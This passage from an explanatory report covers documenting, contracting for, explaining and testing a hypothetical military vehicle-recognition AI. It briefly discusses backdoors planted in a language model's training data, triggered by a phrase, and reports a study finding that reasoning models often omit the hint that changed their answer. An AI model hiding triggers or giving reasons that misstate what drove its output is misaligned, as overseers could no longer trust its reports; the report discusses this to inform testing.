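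Programmes may not use a toolkit just because it is online. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the department's responsible AI work in *Artificial Intelligence*. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. At that point the office in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council meant to coordinate the work had not met between late 2024 and August 2025, according to the summary of GAO's findings in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects do not always follow the guidelines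 closely.

A newer document, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), has more force. This instruction has been in effect since 8 September and applies to most of the department's software. For each AI-enabled capability, the department's organisations must set measurable benchmarks, check them before deployment and monitor them in use. They must also keep a list of software components and a verifiable history of how they built the software.

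Software teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". This clause is in the part of the instruction about AI that helps programmers, so it may cover the model that wrote some of the recogniser's code rather than the recogniser's own model. But the stated purpose includes the traceability of "AI-driven components", which suggests a broader reading. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) highlights a related rule that developers remain fully accountable for code that AI generates.

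The instruction does not specifically require documentation of the labellers' instructions, the reasons for design decisions or known failures. It also exempts software developed with research and prototype funding until the software moves into acquisition or operational use. By then the team may have forgotten much of what an auditor would want to know.

### How much to write down

DIU estimated that a worksheet takes two to six hours at each of the three stages, although risky projects may need much longer. It still called the demand on staff "considerable", because each project needed technical experts as well as a manager. Some companies sent answers that were too short for reviewers to judge whether the project met the guidelines.

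Training software can automatically save the settings, code version, file hash and date of every run, but someone has to write down why Lindqvist rejected a threshold of 0.86. A sensible team automates the routine entries and spends its writing time on decisions that changed what the system does or what risk somebody accepted. The recogniser needs more of this written documentation than software that schedules lorry repairs. DIU had no systematic method for sorting projects in this way, so it wanted a short risk assessment to do so before they began.

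Secrecy makes the choice harder, because an enemy could use a list of known failures to learn how to disguise a tank. Training images may also reveal where a drone flew or how well its camera works. The Department of War instruction treats even unclassified design documents, source code and test data as controlled information when the software has a specific military use. If the army classified the whole record at the level of its most secret item, most analysts could not read the warning about civilian lorries.

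The usual solution is to keep a full record for people with the right clearance and a shorter one for users. The shorter version can warn that the recogniser often misclassifies snow-covered civilian lorries as military, without including the images that showed this. Where the team has to leave something out, it should mark the omission and say who holds the information, so that readers can tell whether a test is secret or was never done.

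One vendor in the DIU pilot did not want to describe how it checked for unintended bias, because the description might reveal how its algorithm worked. DIU promised confidentiality, explained that it did not need the source code, and asked instead for the metrics the vendor used in training and deployment. This resolved all the vendor's concerns.

Metrics were enough to answer that question, but they come from the company selling the product. An inquiry into a bad recommendation might also need the training images and the exact model file. DIU also found that most vendors were slow or reluctant to share their plans for updating and monitoring a model after deployment unless the government specifically required it.

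### What the contract has to secure

As with the armed drone, the army can count on seeing only the records its contract covers. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) call the contract a critical opportunity because it settles what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for certain risks and failures. They recommend using it to secure the documents lawyers need to review a weapon, and to require new assessments as a system changes. They also want governments to publish their expectations of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documentation and test methods.

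The SIPRI study does not draft model clauses. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and what happens when a system cannot be used in line with the principles. The CDAO checklist adds usage rights, access to data and access for auditing the model, and asks whether the buyer and supplier have agreed who is accountable if something goes wrong. A buyer could turn these ideas into clauses for the recogniser along these lines:

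- **Access:** with every version, the company delivers the model file, the data and model cards, the traceability matrix and the full test results. It keeps the training images for ten years and lets authorised officials inspect them.
- **Audit:** the army or an independent evaluator may test any version with images that the company has not seen. The evaluator must protect the company's secrets, and the company must answer written questions within ten working days.
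- **Change notices:** the company gives 30 days' notice before changing the model, training data, threshold or any outside component. No change reaches a unit until a named official approves it, and the previous version stays available in case the new one fails.
- **Failures:** the company reports any newly discovered fault that could cause a civilian vehicle to receive a military label within 24 hours, including faults found by its other customers.

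The audit clause is useful only if the army can carry out an audit. Goussac and Boulanin stress that demanding assurances from a supplier is different from verifying them, and suggest that governments either develop their own experts or hire trusted outside evaluators. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit knew of no AI audit the department had done on a deployed system. Military customers also rarely set aside money for monitoring, so they often relied on vendors to monitor themselves.

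These clauses cost money, and a supplier can't price work that the buyer adds later, so DIU recommended including the documentation in the original statement of work. American officials have general procedures for buying records from contractors. The Department of War's *Acquisition and Management of Contractor-Prepared Data* (2025) updated them for the first time since a 1993 manual and its amendments. The difficulty with AI is knowing which records to order. ARI would require some of these records, in the form of a standard model card, before the government awards a contract. The card would have sections on tests, representative training data, known failures and appropriate uses.

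### Models whose training data the buyer never sees

Suppose version 3.0 of the recogniser adds a commercial language model that writes a short summary of each vehicle's movements for the analyst. The company that sells the recogniser did not train this model and does not know what text it was trained on. The model's developer probably won't disclose this to the company or the army, and may release a new version every month. Much of the specimen record would be impossible to complete.

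The buyer can still record the exact version of the language model, the instructions and settings it uses, and how well the model summarises a fixed set of vehicle histories that analysts have checked. Under "training data", the buyer should write that the developer did not disclose the data, and name the official who accepted that risk. Testing cannot fully replace knowledge of the data, because somebody might have planted examples in the training text that make the model behave badly only when its input contains a particular phrase. A test set without that phrase would not trigger the behaviour.

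Frequent updates also limit how long analysts can use a tested version. If testing takes three weeks and the developer withdraws each version after a month, analysts have only about a week with it. Goussac and Boulanin note that buying AI as a continuously updated service undermines the assumption that a buyer receives a finished product to test and certify. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, raise the same concern about the Pentagon's process for buying software, which must handle changing data and evolving models.

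The buyer can ask for a fixed version that the developer will support for six months or a year, running on computers the army controls. This conflicts with the Pentagon's aim of using new models within 30 days of release, but it would make it easier to comply with NSPM-11's rule against material changes the government has not approved. A monthly update with a quick test may be acceptable when the language model only writes summaries to save an analyst some reading. The case for a fixed version is much stronger if the model starts to influence which vehicles the analyst nominates.

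### How records fail

Some teams write their development records after the fact. A company may spend two years on a prototype with few documentation requirements, win a production contract and then have three weeks to reconstruct its decisions. The result often looks better than an honest record because it gives a tidy reason for every choice and leaves out failed attempts. An auditor should be suspicious if all the entries date from the week before a review, or if the reason for a decision in March depends on a test from June. Development software that saves a dated copy of each change makes such reconstruction easier to detect.

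Other records were once accurate but are now out of date. The model card for version 2.2 might still accompany the recogniser after the update to 2.3, so analysts would read about a version that makes half as many errors on civilian vehicles in snow as 2.3 does. The simplest check is to compare the hash in the record with the hash of the file on the ground station. Warning signs also include test dates earlier than the model's training date, owners who left the company long ago and broken links. The Responsible AI Toolkit has had this problem too. In 2025, its checklist sent teams to Gamechanger, a policy search tool that the CDAO planned to retire on 26 June 2026 in favour of a search function on another system.

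Even a complete and current record may go unread. If the condition that Ives set appears only on page 140 of a file in the programme office, a winter unit may install version 2.3 without learning that it needs a second source. Access logs can show whether anyone has opened the file. If units keep reporting a fault as new when it has been on the list for months, that also suggests they are not reading the record. The quickest test is probably to ask a few analysts to name one thing the recogniser gets wrong. The CDAO checklist includes a question about whether people in different roles can understand and access the cards, but the team that wrote the cards may be too ready to answer yes.

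### Does documentation only slow delivery?

Writing records takes time that engineers could spend on the software. In a war like the one in Ukraine, where the enemy adapts quickly, a team that needed six weeks of paperwork for every small change would lose much of the value of its updates.

But poor records also cause delays. If version 2.3 performs badly in its first snowfall, engineers who know which images they added can restore version 2.2 and start looking for the cause that afternoon, while engineers without that information may have to repeat months of work. Goussac and Boulanin argue that clear expectations at the start also save time, because suppliers don't have to redesign a product later or answer repeated requests for documents. Under the September instruction, officials who authorise software are supposed to accept standard security evidence from other parts of the department,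 so that each part doesn't repeat the same assessment.

DIU noticed that the companies in its 2022 pilot that understood the responsible AI requirements well also tended to perform better overall. This is weak evidence that documentation improves performance, because there were only eleven companies and well-run companies may be better at both.

Recording bad results sometimes delays a release. Version 2.3 failed its test on civilian vehicles, and the company could have delivered it sooner by reporting only the rise in accuracy from 86% to 93%. Because the matrix listed civilian errors separately, Ives could release the update with a condition for snow. Without those figures, she would have had to either approve it for all winter use without knowing the risk or hold it back until somebody repeated the tests.

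## Making a system understandable to the people who use it

An analyst who believes the recogniser identifies lorries the way a person does may read Ives's condition for snow and still ignore it, seeing little reason to look for a second source.

### Who needs to understand what

Understanding a system can mean knowing how it works in general, for example that the recogniser compares a vehicle with patterns in its training images and has no information about who is driving. It can also mean knowing why the system gave a particular output, or when not to trust it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, considered all three when it began a programme on explainable AI. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) lists questions a user might want to ask a machine, including "Why did you do that?" and "When do you fail?"

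Different jobs call for different answers. For the recogniser, a reasonable division would be:

| Role | How it works in general | Why it gave this output | When not to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | In full, including data and code | Needed to find and fix faults | Needed to plan new training |
| Tester | Enough to design tests that could expose a weakness | Useful when a result looks odd | The main thing the tests should establish |
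| Lawyer | Enough to judge whether the tests match the intended use | Mostly after an incident | Needed to set conditions on use |
| Operator (the analyst) | A simple but accurate picture | Sometimes, if there is time to use it | Essential for each kind of scene |
| Commander | What the software does and what it leaves to people | Rarely before an attack | Essential for the area and the mission |

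In practice, commanders understand the least about each system, because they may rely on dozens and never touch most of them. Marijan expects operators to learn the principles behind a system's outputs and then pass on what they know to commanders. This is sensible, but it means a commander can pick up an analyst's misunderstanding of the recogniser and have no way to notice the mistake.

### Simpler models, heatmaps and examples

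The most direct way to make a model understandable is to build a simpler one. A decision tree with six yes-or-no questions fits on a page, and a user can follow a case through it. Trees work well on tables of facts, such as a vehicle's speed and length, but poorly on raw pixels. One compromise is to have a neural network detect parts, such as tracks or a gun barrel, and a short written rule assign a label based on those parts. An analyst can then check the rule, but not how the network detected the parts.

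Engineers can also leave the complex model in place and fit a simple one to its outputs. The simple model only approximates the complex one, and it may be least accurate on the unusual cases that matter most. Marijan cites critics who call the result an "ersatz understanding".

Developers can also make a model's mistakes easier for users to predict. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which 25 participants formed a more accurate idea of a model when it had fewer irrelevant features, its errors were less random and the boundary between its categories was simpler. This suggests that an analyst might do better with a recogniser that fails on nearly every snow-covered lorry than with one that makes slightly fewer errors but makes them at random.

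For images, the most common kind of explanation is a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that influenced the output. Many methods calculate it from the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image, S is the model's score and E shows how much a slight change in each pixel would change the score. Another method, occlusion, covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls.

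Suppose version 2.3 gives a snow-covered lorry a score of 0.83, just above the threshold for "military". When an engineer covers the wheels with a grey square, the score drops to 0.82. Covering the roof instead lowers it to 0.46, so the heatmap shows a red patch on the roof. The heatmap does not show whether the shape of the roof or the snow on it raised the score, so the engineer finds a picture of the same lorry with the snow cleared off. If that picture scores 0.35, the snow probably raised the score, which would support the suspicion that the unbalanced winter images caused the problem.

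The engineer learned something useful only by running another experiment after seeing the heatmap. An analyst with only half a minute to look at the same red patch might conclude that the recogniser had detected a military canvas cover.

Example-based explanations show training images that resemble the new one, usually found by comparing the numbers the network calculates for each. DARPA funded such a tool for radiologists looking for a collapsed lung. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, an overview of the programme by the DARPA official Matt Turek, reports that radiologists in a user study could predict the algorithm's answers better than they could identify the condition itself. For the snowy lorry, the most similar images might all show military lorries in snow. An analyst could take this as confirmation unless they had been told that nine in ten of the winter images showed military vehicles.

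### What a score of 0.83 means

A neural network's score of 0.83 does not necessarily mean an 83% chance that the lorry is military, though analysts will tend to read it that way. Engineers call a score calibrated when it matches how often the label is right. To check, they collect test vehicles with scores close to 0.83 and count how many are military. If 138 out of 200 are, the label is right 69% of the time, and the recogniser is overconfident.

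They can correct this without retraining the network. One common method, temperature scaling, converts the score s into a quantity z and divides it by a number T, which engineers choose using images that played no part in training:

z = ln(s / (1 − s))

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

If T is 2, a score of 0.83 becomes a probability of 0.69. The network still ranks the vehicles in the same order, but the analyst sees a number that better reflects how often the network is right.

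The score is accurate only where the mix of vehicles resembles the mix in the calibration images. In the winter tests, version 2.3 found 92% of military vehicles and marked 6% of civilian ones as military. On a road where one vehicle in twenty is military, a thousand vehicles would include 50 military ones. At those rates, the system would find 46 of them and also mark 57 of the 950 civilian vehicles as military. More than half the vehicles it marked would be civilian, and the analyst could not tell this from scores calibrated on an army training area.

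Warnings can help the analyst when conditions are unfamiliar. The simplest check compares the drone's altitude, the time of day and the location with the limits in the record. A more ambitious check uses the network's own calculations to measure how far a new image lies from the training images, and alerts the analyst if the distance is unusually large. This might catch a camel or a burning bus. It would probably not catch the snowy lorry, which the network mislabels because it resembles thousands of training images.

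Marijan reports that some experts would go further and restrict a system to the settings in which engineers have tested it, and require new approval to use it elsewhere. That would give the analyst a firm limit instead of a warning that is easy to dismiss during a busy shift.

### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

A heatmap can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the model learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output end. If a heatmap reflects what a model has learned, it should change as that learning disappears. They also trained a model on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Its heatmaps should have looked different from those of a model trained on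 the correct labels.

Simple gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed clearly when the weights became random. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. An analyst would find such a map persuasive because it outlines the lorry, but it would look much the same if the recogniser had learned nothing about lorries.

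Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of these results came from the choice of tasks. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, any heatmap may have little else to highlight, whether or not the model works. Some of the earlier conclusions did not hold on simple tasks that they designed. They did not show that heatmaps are reliable, and they considered how to evaluate them an unsolved problem.

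The recogniser draws boxes around vehicles, so tests on object detectors are more relevant to it than tests on classifiers. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied four heatmap methods to three detectors and scored how strongly the heatmaps responded when the detectors' weights were randomised. Every method scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0, but two scored 1 with the older Faster R-CNN. Sensitivity depended more on the detector than on the method, and it also varied between kinds of object.

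These scores are rough because they came from people inspecting maps for only 15 detections. They still suggest that an army cannot assume a well-regarded heatmap tool will work on its own recogniser. The company would have to repeat the randomisation test on version 2.3, preferably for tanks and lorries separately, and again whenever it changed the network's design.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

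An accurate explanation may still not help anyone make a decision. DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, mainly for software that makes recommendations to an analyst and autonomous machines that a person has to supervise. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), the agency hoped a good explanation would give users a better mental model of the system, which would improve their performance and lead them to trust it to the right degree. DARPA meant to measure the performance of the person and machine together, and accepted that a drone that stopped to give explanations might be slower but more likely to succeed.

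About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. Turek reports that users preferred systems that gave explanations. But explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could cancel the benefit. Researchers in the programme also found that people formed very wrong ideas about how an AI worked and were slow to give them up.

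Turek's summary holds that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a less encouraging pattern in studies with 1,626 users. They chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. In one, participants judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
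|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| Person shown the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| Person also shown the words that influenced the AI | 88% |

The AI's help was valuable, but highlighting the words gave no benefit beyond that of the confidence score. Although the average doesn't show it, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people accepted its advice more often in both cases.

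One of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, judging book reviews, did fit Turek's summary. Explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so participants could probably see that the explanation made no sense. An explanation may therefore help people catch errors they could already recognise. It might help an analyst who knows the local farm lorries, but probably not one who sees only a white rectangle from 3,000 metres.

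Explanations also have to be accurate. In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), participants used AI to answer questions about activities in videos. The AI's answers helped significantly only when they came with accurate explanations, and participants did worse with inaccurate explanations than with none. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) had 1,200 participants identify species in pictures. AI assistance made them more accurate, but those who saw explanations copied its wrong answers more often. Participants did not perform significantly better on their own after the AI was removed. Using the recogniser every day may therefore teach analysts less about vehicles than their commanders assume.

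*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People with AI advice and an explanation did better than people without any help, by about half a standard deviation. The explanation added 0.09 of a standard deviation over AI advice alone. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, it added 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, while in the weakest studies it added 0.28. Haag also found no significant difference between heatmap-like explanations, examples, and explanations of what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. Individual studies do find differences. In one described in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), only examples improved people's overall performance.

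Haag's analysis measured accuracy, so it provides little evidence on whether explanations help engineers find a fault or investigators reconstruct an attack. But the evidence favours showing analysts a calibrated probability and a clear statement of the system's limits rather than a heatmap.

Showing users what else the object could be may also help. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) sketches a display for an officer guarding a camp. The software has detected people moving outside the camp and rates "playing" and "running" about equally likely, and "digging" less likely but still quite possible. The officer can also get radio reports from soldiers, which are not available to the software, and the people turn out to be children playing. A display that showed only the top answer would give the officer less reason to ask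 the soldiers. In an early trial, Bansal and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice less often when they also saw the case for the alternative, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

### Reasons written by a language model

Suppose the company also uses the language model in version 3.0, which summarises each vehicle's movements, to write a sentence justifying the label, such as "Marked as military because of its canvas cover and three stops at a fuel depot." Analysts would probably prefer this to a heatmap. But the language model has no access to the calculations of the image network that produced the label, so it can only write a plausible reason for it. If the network reacted to snow, the sentence about canvas is false.

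Using one language model for both the decision and the explanation doesn't fully solve this. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%, so in most cases someone reading the reasoning would not have learned what had changed the answer.

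Developers have since replaced both models, and newer ones may do better. The army can run the same kind of test on whichever model it buys. A tester could add a line to a vehicle's history saying that the previous shift thought it suspicious, and see whether the summary becomes more alarming. If it does, the summary should mention the added line. If the summary instead emphasises the stops at the fuel depot more than before, analysts should not treat its stated reasons as an account of how the model reached its conclusion. They can still use those reasons to find facts to check, such as whether the lorry stopped at the depot at all.

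### The dispute over explainable weapons

The weak results from user studies support Wood (2024), a philosopher who doubts that soldiers need explanations. Wood argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explainability is valuable mainly to the people who design and repair a system. Many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, contain no AI to explain. If a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody can read an explanation during the attack. When a person does oversee the system, a short explanation may leave out the factor that matters, and a full one takes too long to read.

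Wood wants armed forces to think of soldiers as handlers of AI, like soldiers who handle dogs. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, and responds differently to each. He could write down descriptions of them, but a stranger who read that one kind was "faster and more frantic" wouldn't know what to compare it with. Wood thinks handlers gain this kind of knowledge through long experience with one system, and that an explanation can do harm if it persuades an army that anyone can operate the system without that experience. He cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. He blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system and poor teamwork, not an inability to explain the system.

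The comparison with dogs has limits. A handler sees at once when the dog makes a mistake, but an analyst may never learn whether a distant lorry was carrying rockets. A software update can also give the recogniser new weaknesses overnight, a sudden change that dog handlers don't face. Wood assumes that developers acting in good faith will set their systems to avoid false alarms, even if that means missing some targets. The recogniser's maker did the opposite when it kept the threshold at 0.80 because 0.86 missed too many military vehicles.

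In his Lieber Institute commentary, William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks whether good test results are enough if nobody knows how the system reached them. The system might be getting the right answers for the wrong reasons, and the same reasoning could later produce a disastrous answer. He also addresses the objection that people make mistakes too. He argues that investigators can usually identify and understand a person's error, so others can learn from it, whereas an AI's error may remain unexplained.

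Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, with a higher threshold where an error would do more harm, and to measure each system against that threshold before issuing it. He does not conclude that the law forbids every unexplainable system. Once a system was issued, a commander could assume that it was lawful to use within the limits in its official documents. Testers and legal reviewers would then do most of the work of understanding the system, but the commander would still have to know the limits, because the assumption does not hold outside them.

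The International Committee of the Red Cross asks for more in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, which recommends banning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Because this standard concerns a weapon's effects, it does not necessarily require an account of each calculation inside the weapon. An officer might be able to explain why a weapon will strike only radars on a certain hill without knowing how its network recognises them. The proposed ban also covers only autonomous weapons, so it would not apply to software like the recogniser.

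### When reliability can replace an explanation

People rely on many things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had seen what it did in many patients. If the recogniser had been right about thousands of vehicles in the same valley, in the same season and with the same software version, an analyst would have good grounds for using it without a heatmap.

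A test can miss that a recogniser relies on the wrong feature if the test images share the flaw that caused it. For example, two recognisers might each find 92% of military vehicles in snow, one by relying on the shape of the hull and the other by relying partly on the snow. If nearly all the snowy vehicles in the test are military, the two could have almost identical results. In a farming valley in January, the second would mark far more civilian lorries as military. An explanation could reveal the difference before that happened, because a heatmap with red patches on snowy roofs would prompt a tester to photograph some civilian lorries in snow.

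Explanations are therefore more useful for choosing tests than for replacing them. An analyst can rely on a system's reliability in tests instead of an on-screen explanation if the conditions match those of the tests, the software version is the same and the enemy has not found a new way to deceive it. Someone has to check those conditions each time, and Marijan similarly argues that even a well-trained team must understand the basis of a system's reported accuracy. This works less well for investigators and for developers, who cannot fix a fault they have not identified.

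### Finding false understanding

An analyst can talk fluently about the recogniser and still be wrong about it. One warning sign is an analyst who gives the same reason, such as "it looks for gun barrels", for every correct label and cannot explain the incorrect ones. Another is a team that has not rejected a recommendation in months, although the recorded error rate for civilian vehicles in snow is 6%. Asking people whether an explanation was helpful is not enough. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods and found that users' ratings did not predict which ones helped them anticipate a model's behaviour. Only two of the five clearly helped, each in some of the tests.

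A better check is to ask people to predict the system's output. Researchers call this simulatability, and *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) uses it as the basis for a general method of evaluating explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes such an experiment with 242 participants. During training, some saw a model's answers with real explanations, others saw only the answers, and a control group saw heatmaps that marked only the eye-catching parts of the picture. Nobody saw an explanation during the test, because it might have given away the answer.

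An army could adapt this for the recogniser in an afternoon. An instructor picks 40 images that analysts have not seen, half of which version 2.3 labelled correctly and half incorrectly. The analysts are told what each vehicle is and have to say what the recogniser called it. The images are split evenly so that an analyst who trusts the recogniser blindly scores only 20 out of 40, rather than the 90% or more they would score on an ordinary set, where it is nearly always right. An analyst who predicts 17 of the 20 errors, and wrongly expects an error in only 3 of the other images, knows the recogniser well. If most of the missed errors involve snow, the instructor can cover snow next.

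The instructor can test the heatmaps in the same session by mixing in some from a copy of the recogniser with random weights. If analysts find those equally convincing, the heatmaps are raising their confidence without informing them, and the company should remove the heatmaps from the screen.

Having a language model take the test would be cheaper than using busy analysts, and researchers have begun to use language models this way. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that the model can work out the answer without using the explanation, so its score reveals little about whether the explanation would help a person. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, the models did so well on one task without explanations that adding them could help only a little. A language model's score also can't establish whether the analysts on a particular shift understand the version of the system they are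 using.

Commanders need a shorter test. Before a winter operation, an instructor could describe five missions and ask the commander in which of them they would refuse to act on the recogniser's output alone. A commander who would act on its output alone in a snowy village has not understood Ives's condition, even if they hold a training certificate. Analysts and commanders should repeat their tests when version 2.4 arrives.

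## Testing the system and reviewing its legality before fielding

Somebody has to test the recogniser and find its weaknesses before an instructor can quiz analysts about them. A lawyer also has to decide whether the army may use the software, given its error rate, and under what conditions.

### From the company's tests to the lawyer's desk

In developmental tests, engineers check whether a system meets its specification, as the company did when it tried version 2.3 in snow. In operational tests, ordinary users work with the system in conditions like those in war, including an enemy who tries to defeat it. For the recogniser, that means real analysts looking at lorries under camouflage nets near the end of a long shift. The results go to a lawyer, then to the official who decides whether units receive the system.

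For an American weapon, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 assigns most of these jobs:

| Stage | Question | Who is in charge | What they need from the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental tests | Does it meet the specification? | The military department runs them; the research under secretary oversees them | Requirements, sources of training data, earlier failures |
| Operational tests | Does it work for its users in realistic conditions? | The military department runs them; for major or designated programmes, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the plan and judges the results | Intended use, exact version, users' training |
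| Legal review | Would its intended use be lawful? | The military department arranges it; the Pentagon's General Counsel coordinates on significant issues | Conditions of use, results for each condition, known failures |
| Fielding | Is the remaining risk acceptable? | The programme's approving official, plus senior officials for some autonomous weapons | All of the above, and any failures nobody has fixed |

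Testing and legal review overlap in practice. Autonomous weapons that need senior approval must have a preliminary legal review before formal development and a second legal review before fielding. A lawyer who sees the design early can ask for a particular test while it is still easy to add.

The directive would not cover the recogniser as a stand-alone program, but the "Reliable" principle of 2020 would still require testing it within its defined uses throughout its life. An American programme buying it as software would also have to write a Test Strategy during planning. In their study of how the Pentagon buys targeting AI, Lugo and Davis note that the general instructions for the strategy cover matters such as automated data collection and reusable test scripts. The measures specific to AI come from supplementary CDAO guidance.

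William Boothby, the retired air force lawyer, explains in his Lieber Institute commentary what a legal reviewer needs from testers. The test inputs should resemble the real ones in kind, source and quantity, and the system should perform the same tasks it will have in service. Testers should also check whether it reliably alerts the operator when bias, hacking, corrupted software or anything else stops it working as designed. Boothby wants them to have a complete list of such causes, which nobody is likely to compile for a learned model. But the idea is useful for the recogniser, whose only warning of this kind concerns flights above 3,000 metres. The company had not tested that warning in version 2.3.

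### Six false alarms

Suppose the army runs its own tests on version 2.3 before issuing it. It flies drones over open country without snow, and soldiers on the ground record what each vehicle is. The recogniser finds 190 of 200 military vehicles (95%) and marks 6 of 300 civilian vehicles as military (2%).

Another 300 civilian vehicles might have produced three false alarms or ten, so the army needs a range of plausible error rates. If X is the number of false alarms in 300 vehicles, the ends of a 95% interval are the rates that satisfy these equations:

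P(X ≥ 6), if the true rate is p_low, = 0.025

P(X ≤ 6), if the true rate is p_high, = 0.025

The solutions are about 0.7% and 4.3%. A true rate below this range would rarely produce six or more false alarms, and a rate above it would rarely produce six or fewer.

As with the winter results, whether 2% is good enough depends on the traffic. Imagine a road with 980 civilian vehicles and 20 military ones. At 95% detection, the recogniser finds 19 of the military vehicles. If f is its false alarm rate, the share of its recommendations that are right is:

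share right = 19 / (19 + 980f)

| False alarm rate | Military vehicles recommended | Civilian vehicles recommended | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74% (low end) | 19 | about 7 | 72% |
| 2% (measured) | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| 4.3% (high end) | 19 | about 42 | 31% |

An analyst monitoring this road should therefore expect about half the recommendations to be wrong, and the test does not rule out more than two-thirds being wrong. If the road instead carried 980 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, more than 99% of the recommendations would be right at any of these rates.

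The true range could be wider still, because the calculation treats the 300 vehicles as independent. If the drones filmed 60 lorries five times each, one oddly shaped lorry could account for five of the six errors. The army would then know much less about other lorries than if it had filmed 300 different ones. The calculation also fixes the detection rate at exactly 95%, although the army measured that rate on a sample too.

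### Thirty vehicles in snow

Now suppose the army also tests 30 civilian vehicles in snow and the recogniser labels all of them correctly. A programme manager might want to drop Lieutenant Colonel Ives's condition that another source must confirm snowy vehicles marked as military. But if the true error rate is p, the chance of 30 correct labels in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest rate that still gives this result at least a 5% chance is:

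p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

The error rate in snow could therefore be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. In the company's larger test, the system made 24 errors on 400 snowy civilian vehicles, or 6%. At that rate, it would make no errors on 30 vehicles about one time in six. The perfect score is consistent with the company's result, and Ives should keep her condition.

The army would need to test the system on 149 civilian vehicles in snow without an error to show with the same confidence that the rate was no higher than 2%, and on 299 to show that it was no higher than 1%. Testers often can't collect that many examples of a rare condition before winter ends, so they must choose between a weaker claim and a narrower approval.

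### Article 36 and the American equivalent

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It binds the protocol's more than 170 parties, which include Britain, Australia, Russia and China but not the United States, Israel, India or Turkey. The article does not specify who must conduct the review. It also does not require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a review took place or how thorough it was.

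*Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) argues that the duty also reflects customary law, which would bind states outside the protocol, but scholars disagree about this. The dispute matters less for the United States than for some other countries, because American policy has required legal reviews since 1974, three years before states adopted the protocol. Under Directive 3000.09, the military departments must arrange a review when they intend to buy or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, and the review must cover all applicable domestic and international law. However, the Defense Department can change this requirement without amending a treaty.

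It is less clear whether software that only recommends targets needs a review. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that AI used for automatic target recognition is a means of warfare whether it runs in a missile or a data centre, because its legal status depends on its effects. Taken very broadly, this argument could cover a mapping program. But the recogniser's labels influence which vehicles the army attacks, so the case for reviewing it is much stronger than for software that schedules repairs.

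A review might not have prevented the best-known problems with such software. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, the Israeli systems that generated targets in Gaza, could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of Article 36. In their view, the main difficulty was how the military used the systems, including how quickly the systems produced targets and how many they produced. A reviewer who looks only at the software could miss that three analysts will have to check four hundred recommendations a day.

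### What the lawyer can conclude

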